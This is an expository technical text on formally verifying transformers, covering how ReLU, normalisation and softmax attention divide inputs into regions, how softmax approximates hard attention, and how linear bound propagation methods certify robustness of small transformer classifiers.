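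ReLU transformers without normalisation can therefore compute every spline with flat boundaries, but only some splines with curved boundaries. This limit doesn't affect the analysis of a given transformer, because the analysis relies only on the original result that ReLU attention produces finitely many polynomial pieces.

### Gated layers and normalisation

Many language models also multiply inside the feed-forward network, using layers such as SwiGLU. If ReLU replaces SiLU, such a layer with one input x and all weights equal to 1 outputs x² for positive x and zero otherwise. The layer's own boundaries are flat because each gate depends on an affine function of the layer's input, but the output on each piece is quadratic. Boundaries in the next layer can therefore curve even without attention. For example, a gated unit can output x₁x₂ wherever x₁ is positive, and a later unit that receives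 x₁x₂ − 1 switches along the same hyperbola as before. In a block with ReLU attention, a gated layer raises the bound on the degree's growth to a factor of six, so the bound on the degree after 12 blocks is about 2.2 billion.

The polynomial description fails for RMSNorm. With one input and no learned rescaling, RMSNorm computes x/√(x² + ε), which approaches 1 as x grows. A polynomial that stays bounded as x goes to infinity must be constant, but this function keeps rising, so no finite set of polynomial pieces can reproduce it. Lai and colleagues left normalisation out because it "does not fit in our framework", and argued that it is not critical to how a transformer works.

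A solver can make the conditions for RMSNorm polynomial by treating the divisor as a new variable r, with r > 0 and r² equal to the average square plus ε, and defining each normalised entry z by zr = x. More generally, *Semialgebraic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that functions built piecewise from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots are semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe them. Compositions of such functions are also semialgebraic, so a ReLU transformer with RMSNorm still has finitely many pieces, whose conditions an algorithm can in principle decide. This argument does not cover softmax, because the exponential function is not semialgebraic.

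RMSNorm directly before a ReLU unit without a bias leaves that unit's boundary as it was, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign. If the unit has a bias, the boundary can curve. For example, suppose RMSNorm turns a vector x with three entries into z, and ε is negligible. A unit that receives z₁ − 1 is then on when x₁ > 0 and 2x₁² ≥ x₂² + x₃², so its boundary is a round cone.

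Normalisation may be easier to remove than the products. Somani (*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, 2026) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, a piecewise linear relative of ReLU. Somani then used further training to replace all 25 normalisation layers with fixed affine maps, which raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087. Somani still found exact encodings of the learned attention intractable at this size because of the remaining products. To verify one small part of the model, Somani replaced its learned query-key scores with a fixed rule for choosing tokens.

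## Does softmax attention choose between tokens?

Attention has branches when ReLU replaces softmax, as described in the previous section. Softmax comes close to branching when one token's score is far above the rest, because that token then gets nearly all the weight. The strongest argument for reading attention as a set of if-statements starts from this limiting case.

### From softmax to a maximum

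Suppose we divide every score by a temperature τ before applying softmax. With the earlier scores of 3, 7 and 4, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the second token's weight from 0.936 to 0.997, and lowering it to 0.25 raises the weight to 0.99999. An ordinary transformer has τ = 1 if the scores already include the division by √d.

A function called log-sum-exp explains what happens as τ approaches zero:

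$$\mathrm{LSE}_\tau(s) = \tau \log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the score of token j is exactly that token's attention weight. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, give a short proof that it tends to the maximum. Let M be the highest of n scores. Taking M out of the sum leaves

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\tau(s) = M + \tau \log \sum_j e^{(s_j-M)/\tau}.$$

Each term of the remaining sum is at most 1, and the term for the highest score equals 1, so the sum lies between 1 and n. Log-sum-exp therefore exceeds the maximum by at most τ log n, which goes to 0 as τ does. The maximum is piecewise linear, and its derivatives, 1 for the highest score and 0 for the others, are the weights of hard attention.

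With only two tokens, the first one's weight is σ((s₁ − s₂)/τ), so this is the same limit that turns SiLU's gate into ReLU's.

### One cell per winning token

If the keys and values are fixed and only the query q varies, token j has the highest score when q·kⱼ ≥ q·kₗ for every other token l. These inequalities are linear in q, so the queries that satisfy them form a polyhedron, and hard attention returns the value vⱼ for every query in it.

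For example, suppose the keys are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2) and the query is (a, b). Ignoring the scaling by √d, the scores are 2a, 2b and −2a − 2b. The first token scores highest where a ≥ b and 2a + b ≥ 0, the second where b ≥ a and a + 2b ≥ 0, and the third in the rest of the plane. These three cells are wedges that meet at the origin. A fourth token with the key (0.5, 0.5) could never outscore all the others, because its key lies inside the triangle formed by their keys and its score is therefore always a weighted average of theirs. Even when the query equals its key, it scores 0.5 while the first two tokens score 1.

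Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, identify this partition as a power diagram. The more familiar Voronoi diagram assigns every point to the nearest of several sites. A power diagram first subtracts a fixed number from the squared distance to each site, which enlarges the cells of some sites at the expense of others. Here the sites are the keys, and the identity

$$\|q-k_j\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k_j$$

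shows that the highest score goes with the smallest adjusted distance. The number subtracted is the squared length of the key, so long keys have an advantage. If all keys have the same length, the nearest key wins.

These cells are close counterparts of the paths in a ReLU network. Each cell has a path condition made of linear inequalities, and the head's output is constant within the cell. Adding the input back through the residual connection makes the result affine. But unlike a ReLU network, hard attention jumps between values at cell boundaries, so a proof has to treat tied scores separately.

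Hard attention compares only the scores and returns the value of the token with the highest score. For scores of 3, 7 and 4 and values of 10, 1 and 0, it returns 1, although the largest sum of score and value is 13. Alpay and Senturk wrongly conclude that it returns the largest sum, and that a stack of layers therefore finds the best path through a graph of tokens. In their own example, the direct link into the last token scores 5 and the best two-step route totals 8. They say the model selects the two-step route, but the links into the last token score 5, 4 and 1, so hard attention takes the direct one. As Su and Liu explain, sums of scores and values appear only if the values change exponentially as the temperature falls, whereas a trained model's values stay fixed.

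### How many regions there are

With several heads, a pattern records one winner per head, so N tokens and H heads allow at most Nᴴ patterns in a block. The length d of the token vectors also limits the count. Every cell is a cone with its tip at the origin, so counting cells amounts to counting the pieces of a sphere with d − 1 dimensions, and heads beyond that number no longer raise the exponent. Each further block can divide every existing region again. For a model with L blocks and fixed H and d, Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of affine regions grows with N as

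$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}.$$

The ReLU feed-forward networks contribute only a factor that doesn't depend on N.

To show that some weights reach this rate, they construct a network that repeatedly folds its input space. Each head reads one coordinate, and its keys lie on a parabola, so the winning token indicates which of N equal intervals contains the coordinate. The winner's value then moves a small box of inputs from that interval to a common location, and the feed-forward network stretches the box back over the original range. The next block can then divide it into N intervals again.

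The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, 12 heads per block, vectors of length 768 and a context of up to 1,024 tokens. The exponent is 144, so the maximum is about 10⁴³³ regions if we ignore constant factors. Doubling the context would multiply that maximum by about 2 × 10⁴³. A trained model may have far fewer regions than this, but the formula shows that path explosion in attention depends on the length of the prompt as well as the size of the network.

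The count applies to a simplified model. One query vector varies while the keys and values in every block stay fixed, the temperature is zero, and the feed-forward networks use ReLU, without LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The upper bound also assumes that no boundary in a later block contains a whole region. In full self-attention the keys also depend on the input, and Su and Liu note that the comparisons between scores then become quadratic in general, like the path conditions of ReLU attention.

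Treating the keys as fixed is nearly realistic when only the last token changes in a model that reads from left to right, because the keys and values at all earlier positions then stay the same in every block. But the last position also attends to itself, and that score is still quadratic in that position's vector.

### The same winner at every temperature

Exponentials preserve order, so the token with the highest score also has the highest weight at every positive temperature. An ordinary softmax head therefore has the same boundaries between cells as hard attention. This is the best argument for seeing branches in attention, because the path conditions carry over without approximation.

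The formulas do not carry over because softmax is real-analytic, so the head's output is generally not affine on any open set, as Su and Liu acknowledge. Like the signs in a GELU network, the winning tokens divide queries into finitely many classes, but the head does not apply a single affine function within each class.

Softmax does approach a constant well inside a cell. Let δ be the winner's margin, the amount by which its score exceeds the next highest, and let D be the largest distance between the winner's value vᵢ and any other token's value. Su and Liu prove that

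$$\|\text{output} - v_i\| \le D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

The proof follows from the fact that each of the other N − 1 tokens has a weight of at most e^(−δ/τ) and can move the output away from vᵢ by at most D times that weight. The rate at which the output changes with the query also has a bound that shrinks at the same exponential rate.

At τ = 1, the bound on the error is the following multiple of D:

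| Margin δ | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 674 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 0.031 |

The output is a weighted average of the values, so it is never further than D from vᵢ, and entries above 1 give no information. To guarantee an error of at most 1% of D, the margin must be at least log(100(N − 1)). This is 11.5 for 1,000 tokens and 16.1 for 100,000, and each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3. The bound is not especially pessimistic when many tokens score about the same. If 99,999 tokens all score exactly 10 below the top token, the top token receives only 18% of the weight.

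*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a finite vocabulary keeps a given model's scores, and so the gaps between them, within fixed limits. Every attention weight must therefore eventually shrink towards zero as the input grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also finds that the score gap must grow logarithmically with input length for softmax to stay concentrated. These results apply to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any real prompt. If the scores in a head can differ by 30, one token among 100,000 can still hold practically all the weight.

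### Why the number of close competitors matters

The margin bound is calculated as if every other token's score were only δ below the highest, though in practice most may be much lower. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) considers scores that fall by at least γ with each step away from the winning position. At τ = 1, the other tokens' weights then shrink like a geometric series, and the error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, however long the input. For γ = 5, this bound is less than 3% of the largest value.

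Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this observation into a general test. Let C(t) be the number of tokens, including the top one, whose scores lie within t of the highest, and let Λ be the largest value of (log C(t))/t over all positive t. If 1/τ grows faster than Λ as the context lengthens, all the weight goes to one token in the limit. If it grows more slowly, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes. When every other token scores δ below the highest, Λ is (log N)/δ, which agrees with the margin bound. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) also finds a threshold proportional to log N in a model where the gaps between the top scores stay roughly constant.

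*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches linear attention on long prompts whose token vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Weighting such a distribution by the exponential of a linear score shifts its average in proportion to the query, so the head's output becomes a single linear function of the query, with no branches. Real text does not follow this distribution, but the result shows that softmax has a natural simplification other than hard attention.

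### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Many proofs about what transformers can compute assume hard attention, so Yang and colleagues asked when ordinary softmax attention can replace it. A 2020 result by Michael Hahn limits when it can. If a softmax transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position embeddings and no operation that can amplify small differences without limit, then changing one token in an input of length n changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. With hard attention, changing one token can change the output by a fixed amount, however long the input is.

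A simulation must therefore drop one of these conditions. It can lower the temperature as the input grows, let the position embeddings grow, round intermediate results, or use a normalisation layer without the constant ε. Yang and colleagues show that a low enough temperature lets softmax attention simulate any transformer with average-hard attention, in which tokens tied for the highest score share the weight equally, without changing its parameters. Let γ(n) be the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower one, over all inputs of length n. This gap is positive because there are finitely many inputs of each length. If γ(n) shrinks as 1/n and the initial vectors grow no faster than a power of n, the inverse temperature 1/τ only needs to grow as n log n. Ignoring constants, 1/τ is then about 6,900 for 1,000 tokens and 1.2 million for 100,000.

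Depth adds a complication. If the vectors entering a layer are already off by ε, Yang and colleagues bound the error after the layer by a constant times

$$x_{\max}\left(n\,e^{-\gamma(n)/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where x_max is the largest entry in the initial vectors, or 1 if that is larger. The first term is the new error from using softmax, and it has the same form as Su and Liu's bound. The second is the inherited error, which a lower temperature makes worse. The exponential eventually outweighs this amplification, but the constants grow exponentially with the number of layers.

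For yes-or-no values, a feed-forward network can completely remove a small error from attention before it reaches the next layer. Two ReLU units are enough to return exactly 0 for inputs below ¼ and exactly 1 for inputs above ¾. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives log 8N as a sufficient margin for values of 0 and 1 with N tokens, which is 9.0 for 1,000 tokens and 13.6 for 100,000. It also notes that soft and hard attention agree exactly once e^(−γ/τ) is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this takes a gap γ of roughly 100 times the temperature τ.

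At a fixed temperature, such guarantees usually hold only up to some input length. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), for example, transfers a hard-attention construction to softmax with such a limit. All of these results also concern weights chosen for the purpose, so whether trained heads have comparable margins is an empirical question.

### How concentrated attention is in language models

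Trained models look close to hard attention largely because the first token gets most of the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B on web text and found that the first token received 71% of the weight on average. The entropy of the attention weights averaged 1.21, about the same as an even split between three tokens. Without the first token, it rose to 2.61, equivalent to an even split between about 14. Their sequences had at most 512 tokens, so attention could be more spread out on longer prompts.

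The first token is an attention sink, a position that attracts weight without carrying much meaning. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how much each token contributes to the output, accounting for the length and direction of its value vector. By this measure, the first token contributed only 14%. Replacing softmax with hard attention would therefore often keep the sink's value and discard the tokens that supply most of the output. Removing the tokens with the most attention, including sinks, made the models collapse, so the sink still matters.

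A head that puts almost all its attention on the sink resembles a ReLU unit that is off. If every prompt begins with the same marker, that marker attends only to itself, so its value is the same for every prompt. The head then adds nearly the same vector regardless of the text. The margin bound is useful for such heads, but they contribute little information.

Evidence from longer prompts is less favourable to hard attention. In Qwen-7B-Chat, Hayase and Karakida found that two or more tokens tied for the highest score, to within numerical precision, in 7% to 9% of the cases they sampled, leaving a margin of zero. In the remaining cases, the gap between the top score and the densest cluster of scores below it shrank as the context grew. As a result, Λ grew roughly as log N raised to a power between 1.7 and 2.3, faster than a constant margin would imply. Longer contexts therefore need a larger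 margin for the same accuracy, while the closest competing scores move nearer to the top score. These measurements come from nine documents and from contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, four times the length Qwen was trained on. In a small GPT model tested within its training length, the power was only 0.5 to 0.7.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that in contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the 10,000 positions with the most attention held most of the weight on average. A cutoff that high suggests a long tail of small weights, though the result doesn't show how much weight the top position held.

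Averages also hide large differences between heads. In a Llama model reading 8,000 tokens, *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that heads tended to give the most weight to the same tokens and differed mainly in how widely they spread their weight. Some attended only to the top few tokens, while others kept substantial weight on many more. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) separates "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays very low for every query, from "dynamic" heads, whose entropy changes with the query. A verifier could try the margin bound on a rigid head if the same token's score stays far enough above the others for every input being verified. For a head that spreads its weight, knowing which token scores highest reveals little about the output, so the verifier has to bound softmax over a range of scores.

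## How can linear bounds replace the enumeration of paths?

By giving up exactness, a verifier can avoid enumerating the exponentially many paths of a ReLU network or analyzing the difficult formula of a smooth one. It bounds each nonlinear step with a lower and an upper affine function, a pair called a linear relaxation. Bound propagation combines these relaxations through the layers to obtain a guaranteed limit on the output. The calculation stays as simple as it is along one ReLU path, but the result holds for every input in a chosen range.

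### One pass through the GELU network

The GELU network that approximates the larger of two inputs computes

$$f = \mathrm{GELU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{GELU}(x_2) - \mathrm{GELU}(-x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 4 and we want an upper limit on f. For the ReLU version, two linear programs gave the exact limit, 4.

Bound propagation first finds a range for each pre-activation. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −4 and 4, x₂ between 0 and 4, and −x₂ between −4 and 0.

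Next, each unit needs a line. The output adds the first two units, so their lines must lie above them. It subtracts the third, so that line must lie below. On these ranges,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x_1-x_2) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)+2,\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x_2)\le x_2,\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(-x_2)\ge -0.17.$$

Back-substitution then puts these lines into the formula for f, which leaves an affine function of the inputs:

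$$f \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)+2+x_2+0.17 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1+\tfrac{1}{2}x_2+2.17.$$

This is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 4, so the final number is 6.17.

The first unit's pre-activation can have either sign, and one line covers both cases, so the calculation never chooses a path. This makes the bound loose. The method can prove that f stays below 7 but not that it stays below 5, although the true maximum is 4. Bound propagation is sound, meaning that it never proves a false property, but not complete, because it leaves some queries unsettled. When it fails to prove a property, it doesn't produce a counterexample.

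A cruder method, interval bound propagation, carries only the ranges forward. It gives 4 + 4 + 0.17 = 8.17, a worst case in which x₂ is 0 in the first unit and 4 in the second. Back-substitution avoids part of this error because it tracks the shared input, so half of x₂ cancels.

For a classifier, the quantity to bound is usually the margin, the correct label's score minus another label's. If the margin stays positive throughout the range, the answer can't change to that other label. The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards one layer at a time. It replaces each nonlinear value by its lower line if the coefficient in front is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. At the input, this leaves an affine function A·x + c. If each coordinate can move by at most ε from its value in x₀, the margin is at least

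$$A\cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon\sum_j |A_j|,$$

because coordinate j can lower the function by at most ε|Aⱼ|. The lines depend on the ranges of the pre-activations, so the verifier first treats each earlier layer as if it were the output and bounds it in the same way.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, gave the first such method for transformers. Back-substitution through attention takes a lot of computation because every position depends on every other, so the verifier needs coefficients for all pairs of positions. They therefore passed affine bounds forward through attention and used back-substitution elsewhere. Their measure of precision was the certified radius, the largest distance a word's vector can move with the label guaranteed to stay the same. On a small classifier of Yelp reviews, the combined method took 26 seconds and certified an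 average radius of 0.946. Back-substitution throughout took 140 seconds and reached 0.947. Forward propagation alone took 12 seconds but reached only 0.599. Its bounds are looser because the gap between the lower and upper bounds grows with the absolute values of the weights, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel.

### Lines for GELU and SiLU

Where a curve is convex (bends upwards), the chord between two of its points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the reverse is true. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, SiLU is convex between about −2.4 and 2.4, and both are concave outside those intervals. On a range where the curve is entirely convex or entirely concave, a chord and a tangent are enough to bound it from both sides.

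A range that includes a changeover needs more care. Take a GELU unit whose pre-activation lies between −1 and 3. The chord from (−1, −0.159) to (3, 2.996) stays above the curve. The tangent at the midpoint, z = 1, looks like a natural lower line, but at z = 3 it reaches 3.008, slightly above the curve. Using it could lead to a false proof. Moving the point of contact left to about 0.976 makes the tangent meet the curve exactly at the right-hand end. If we round both lines outwards so that neither crosses the curve, we get

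$$1.077z-0.236 \;\le\; \mathrm{GELU}(z)\;\le\; 0.789z+0.631.$$

The upper line is at most about 0.68 too high, and the lower line is at most about 1.15 too low. For SiLU on the same range, the tangent at the midpoint is still valid because the curve turns concave only near 2.4.

Smoothness helps when ranges are narrow. If a pre-activation lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the chord of GELU is at most 0.001 too high, while the chord of ReLU is up to 0.025 too high because ReLU has its corner in the middle. Halving the range divides the error by about four for a smooth function, but only by two around ReLU's corner. However, ReLU needs no relaxation when the range lies entirely on one side of zero.

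There is often no single best line. The tangent at zero, z/2, lies below GELU everywhere. On the range from −1 to 3, it fits better than the earlier lower line at the left end and worse at the right. Which line gives the better final bound depends on how later layers use the unit's output, so some verifiers adjust the lines by gradient descent to improve that bound. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended this technique to GELU in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. They tested it on small four-layer image classifiers, allowing each colour value to change by up to 1/255. For each network, they took 100 images that fixed lines could not verify and for which an attack found no counterexample. With adjusted lines, they verified 44 of the images for a network with 100 units per layer, 33 with 200 units and 27 with 500, before splitting any ranges.

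### Planes for a product

The products in attention and SwiGLU layers need bounds in two variables. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so

$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0.$$

Multiplying this out gives a plane that lies below xy. The other combinations of distances give three more planes:

$$\begin{aligned}
xy &\ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, &\qquad xy &\ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,\\
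xy &\le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, &\qquad xy &\le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.
\end{aligned}$$

Each plane's error equals the product of distances used to derive the plane. The error is zero along two adjacent sides of the rectangle of possible inputs and largest at the corner opposite the one where those sides meet. There it equals the rectangle's area.

Taking the better of the two lower planes at every point gives a tighter bound, called an envelope. Its worst error is

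$$\frac{(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y)}{4},$$

a quarter of the area. To see why, multiply the errors of the two lower planes together. The product contains (x − l_x)(u_x − x), which is at most (u_x − l_x)²/4, and the corresponding factor for y. The two errors therefore multiply to at most the square of a quarter of the area, and the smaller one cannot exceed a quarter of the area. The centre of the rectangle reaches this limit. The upper envelope has the same worst error.

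For example, if x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower planes for the product xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At (0, 0), both planes equal −1, while the product is 0. At (1, 1), the first plane equals −3, while the second equals the product, 1.

An envelope has a crease where its two planes meet, so it is not affine. If a verifier carried both planes through every multiplication, the number of combinations would grow exponentially, much as the number of paths does in a ReLU network. Bound propagation therefore keeps one plane. In 2020, Shi and colleagues looked for the plane with the smallest average error, found that the two candidates tie, and kept the one that is exact where x is smallest.

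The errors add up within each attention score, because a score sums one product per key entry. If keys have length 64 and every query and key entry lies in a range of width 0.2, a single plane can be off by 0.04 per product, and the score can be off by 0.32 after division by √64.

### A ReLU added for the proof

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between the two planes by writing the crease as a ReLU. If a and b are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is

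$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

This ReLU is not part of the network and exists only in the proof. But verifiers already have well-developed ways to relax a ReLU. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αt never lies above ReLU(t), so replacing the ReLU with this line gives a valid upper bound:

$$\min(a,b) \le (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b.$$

The result is a single plane, so back-substitution works as before. Setting α to 0 gives the 2020 choice, setting it to 1 gives the other plane, and values in between mix the two. The lower planes work the same way.

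Every mixture has the same average error over the rectangle, so no value of α is best for all purposes. In the example with x and y between −1 and 1, mixing the lower planes equally gives the constant −1. Its largest error is 2, compared with 4 for each plane alone, but it is no longer exact along the sides where each original plane was. Choosing α helps by placing the error where it does the least harm to the final margin.

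Liu and colleagues offer two versions of their method, BuFFeT. The first picks α = 0 or α = 1 with a rule from ReLU verification that compares how far a − b can go below zero and above it. Under their formula for the range of a − b, these two distances are always equal, because a − b can reach the rectangle's full area in either direction. The rule can choose between the two values of α only if the verifier uses a narrower range, for example one that accounts for the query and key depending on the same input. The second version adjusts all the α values by gradient descent and stops once the margin is provably positive.

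Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the 2020 method on 1,400 tasks, 140 for each of ten sentiment classifiers. The classifiers were transformers with one, two, three or six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, each trained once on film reviews and once on Yelp reviews. Each task was to certify how far the vector of a single word could move without changing the label. With one layer, the three methods certified similar distances. With six layers, the rule-based version certified up to 1.8 times the distance of the 2020 method, and the gradient-based version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These figures are from the most favourable tasks, but the gradient-based version did worse than the 2020 method on only one task.

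The extra precision takes more computing time. On average, the gradient-based version took between 34 and 97 times as long as the 2020 method. For the six-layer model of film reviews, it took 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds. The rule-based version took at most 1.7 times as long as the 2020 method.

### Softmax over a range of scores

A softmax weight depends on every score in its row, so a line in one variable can't bound it. The 2020 method bounds each exponential by lines, adds the results, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies using the planes above. Each step adds its own error. The lower lines for the exponentials must stay positive, because otherwise the sum could reach zero and its reciprocal would have no upper limit.

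Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, kept curved bounds for as long as possible and drew a plane only at the end. The logarithm of the first attention weight is

$$\log a_1 = s_1 - \log\sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The second term is log-sum-exp, which is convex, so log a₁ is concave. Exponentiating log a₁ recovers a₁, and replacing that exponential with its chord gives a concave function above a₁. Any plane tangent to this function is an upper bound on a₁. For the lower bound, replacing each exponential in the denominator of softmax with its chord gives a convex function below a₁, whose tangent planes are lower bounds.

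The improvement was large for image models. On a digit classifier with attention, Wei and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 5/256 of its full range. The best of the new bounds certified 71.6% of 500 test images, compared with 30.0% for the older linear bounds. On a transformer for film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues later combined these softmax bounds with BuFFeT on a three-layer model. At a fixed distance, the softmax bounds improved the guaranteed margin by an average of 1.2%, BuFFeT by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%.

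Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed the softmax relaxation altogether from one part of the problem. When back-substitution reaches an attention head, the margin depends on the weights only through a sum

$$\sum_j c_j a_j,$$

where cⱼ is a lower bound on the effect that token j's value has on the margin. The verifier doesn't need a separate bound on each weight. It needs the smallest possible value of this sum when each score can lie anywhere in its own range. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi call the set of allowed scores a score box, and they compute the minimum over it exactly.

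The method starts by writing yⱼ for e^(sⱼ), which turns the sum into an average of the coefficients with weights yⱼ:

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Suppose we vary only yᵢ. Let D be the sum of the other y values and A the sum of the other cⱼyⱼ. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is

$$\frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i+D)^2}.$$

The numerator does not contain yᵢ, so the derivative never changes sign, and the average is smallest at one end of token i's range. Repeating this for every token shows that a minimum lies at a corner of the box, where each score is at one end of its range.

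With K tokens there are 2ᴷ corners, but most cannot be the minimum. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards its coefficient, which lowers the average only if the coefficient is below it. At the minimum, tokens with coefficients below the minimum value therefore have their highest scores, and tokens with coefficients above it have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, we only need to check the K + 1 possible cut-offs between the two groups.

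Take c = (−1, 0, 2) with every score between 0 and 1, so that each y lies between 1 and e:

| Tokens at their highest score | Value of the sum |
|---|---|
| none | (−1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0.333 |
| first | (−e + 0 + 2)/(e + 2) = −0.152 |
| first and second | (−e + 0 + 2)/(2e + 1) = −0.112 |
| all three | (−e + 0 + 2e)/(3e) = 0.333 |

The minimum is about −0.15. Bounding each weight separately would give −0.27, because it combines the largest first weight with the smallest third weight. These cannot occur together, since the first weight is largest when the second score is low and the third weight is smallest when that score is high.

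Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation verifier, and tested it on small attention models that read an image as a sequence of patches. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches. When each pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of correctly classified images that were certified rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 patches, the share rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 patches, it rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%.

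Another test used a complete block, with a feed-forward network after attention, to classify pictures of clothing. The model classified 70.8% correctly. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, the certified share of all pictures rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The reported certificates rely on floating-point arithmetic, while the proofs assume exact real numbers. No certified margin in this test was within 0.0001 of zero, so rounding is unlikely to have changed the count.

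A verifier that adjusts its lines sometimes certifies more cases than the exact softmax step. On a small attention block with a residual connection, adjusted lines certified 41.0% of cases at 0.03, compared with 33.7% for the exact step. At 0.05, the exact step certified more cases, 16.3% compared with 6.7%, and was about 50 times faster.

The advantage shrank on longer sequences. In a test on artificial attention problems, the method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. Some of the cases with 32 or more tokens may have been impossible to certify, because the smallest margins an attack could find were close to zero, averaging 0.07 with 32 tokens and 0.01 with 128. But the guaranteed margins averaged around −0.5, so the bounds were also very loose.

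### What a score box discards

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better if it uses only the coefficients and a separate range for each score.

The box treats the scores as independent, but all the scores in a row share the same query. Suppose there are only two tokens, and their keys are identical. Their scores are then always equal, so each token gets a weight of one half. With coefficients −1 and 1, the weighted sum is always zero. A verifier that has only the range from 0 to 1 for each score must allow for the first score being 1 and the second 0, which gives −0.46.

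The box also treats scores and values as if they varied independently. Changing a token's vector changes both its key and its value, but the verifier combines the worst scores with the worst values even if no single input produces both. It does this for every query position and adds the results, although the worst cases for different positions may require different inputs.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured each source of error's contribution on tiny problems. For a single row of attention, replacing Wei and colleagues' bounds with the exact minimum improved the guaranteed margin by 0.048. The remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the bounds on the values and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In a separate problem with a ReLU network after attention, relaxing that network reduced the margin by 0.625. Softmax is therefore only one of several sources of lost precision,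 and often not the largest.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

An error in one layer widens the ranges in the next, and lines and planes fit worse over wider ranges. This can happen even when the network does nothing. As shown earlier, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) equals z exactly, so a stack of such layers returns its input unchanged. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1. For a range from −r to r, the tangent at the midpoint and the chord give

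$$\frac{z}{2}\;\le\;\mathrm{GELU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{z}{2}+r\bigl(\Phi(r)-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

The upper bound on a layer's output is then z + r(Φ(r) − ½) instead of z. The guaranteed limit on the output is 1.34 after one layer, 1.89 after two, 2.78 after three, and about 47 after ten, although the true output never exceeds 1.

A better choice of lines solves the problem here. If the verifier bounds the output from above using the tangent to the subtracted unit at −1, the limit stays at exactly 1 in every layer. This is why adjusting the lines can help so much in deep networks. It also fits BuFFeT's results, where choosing better planes helped only a little with one layer and much more with six. In trained networks, however, adjustment removes only part of the error, as the GELU image classifiers showed.

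Products make the growth worse because their error depends on the widths of both factors' ranges. If both widths double, the error quadruples. Every attention layer contains two such products, with the exponentials of softmax between them.

Shi and colleagues' experiments from 2020 show the effect in trained transformers. They compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that would change the label. These are averages for ten Yelp reviews with one changed word:

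| Layers | Radius from intervals alone | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The true radius lies between the last two columns, because a vector that belongs to no word might change the label at a smaller distance than the nearest word that does. As depth increased, the distance to that word and the models' accuracy hardly changed, but the radius from linear bounds fell from 48% of that distance to 7%. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. On film reviews the decline was slower, from 69% to 29%.

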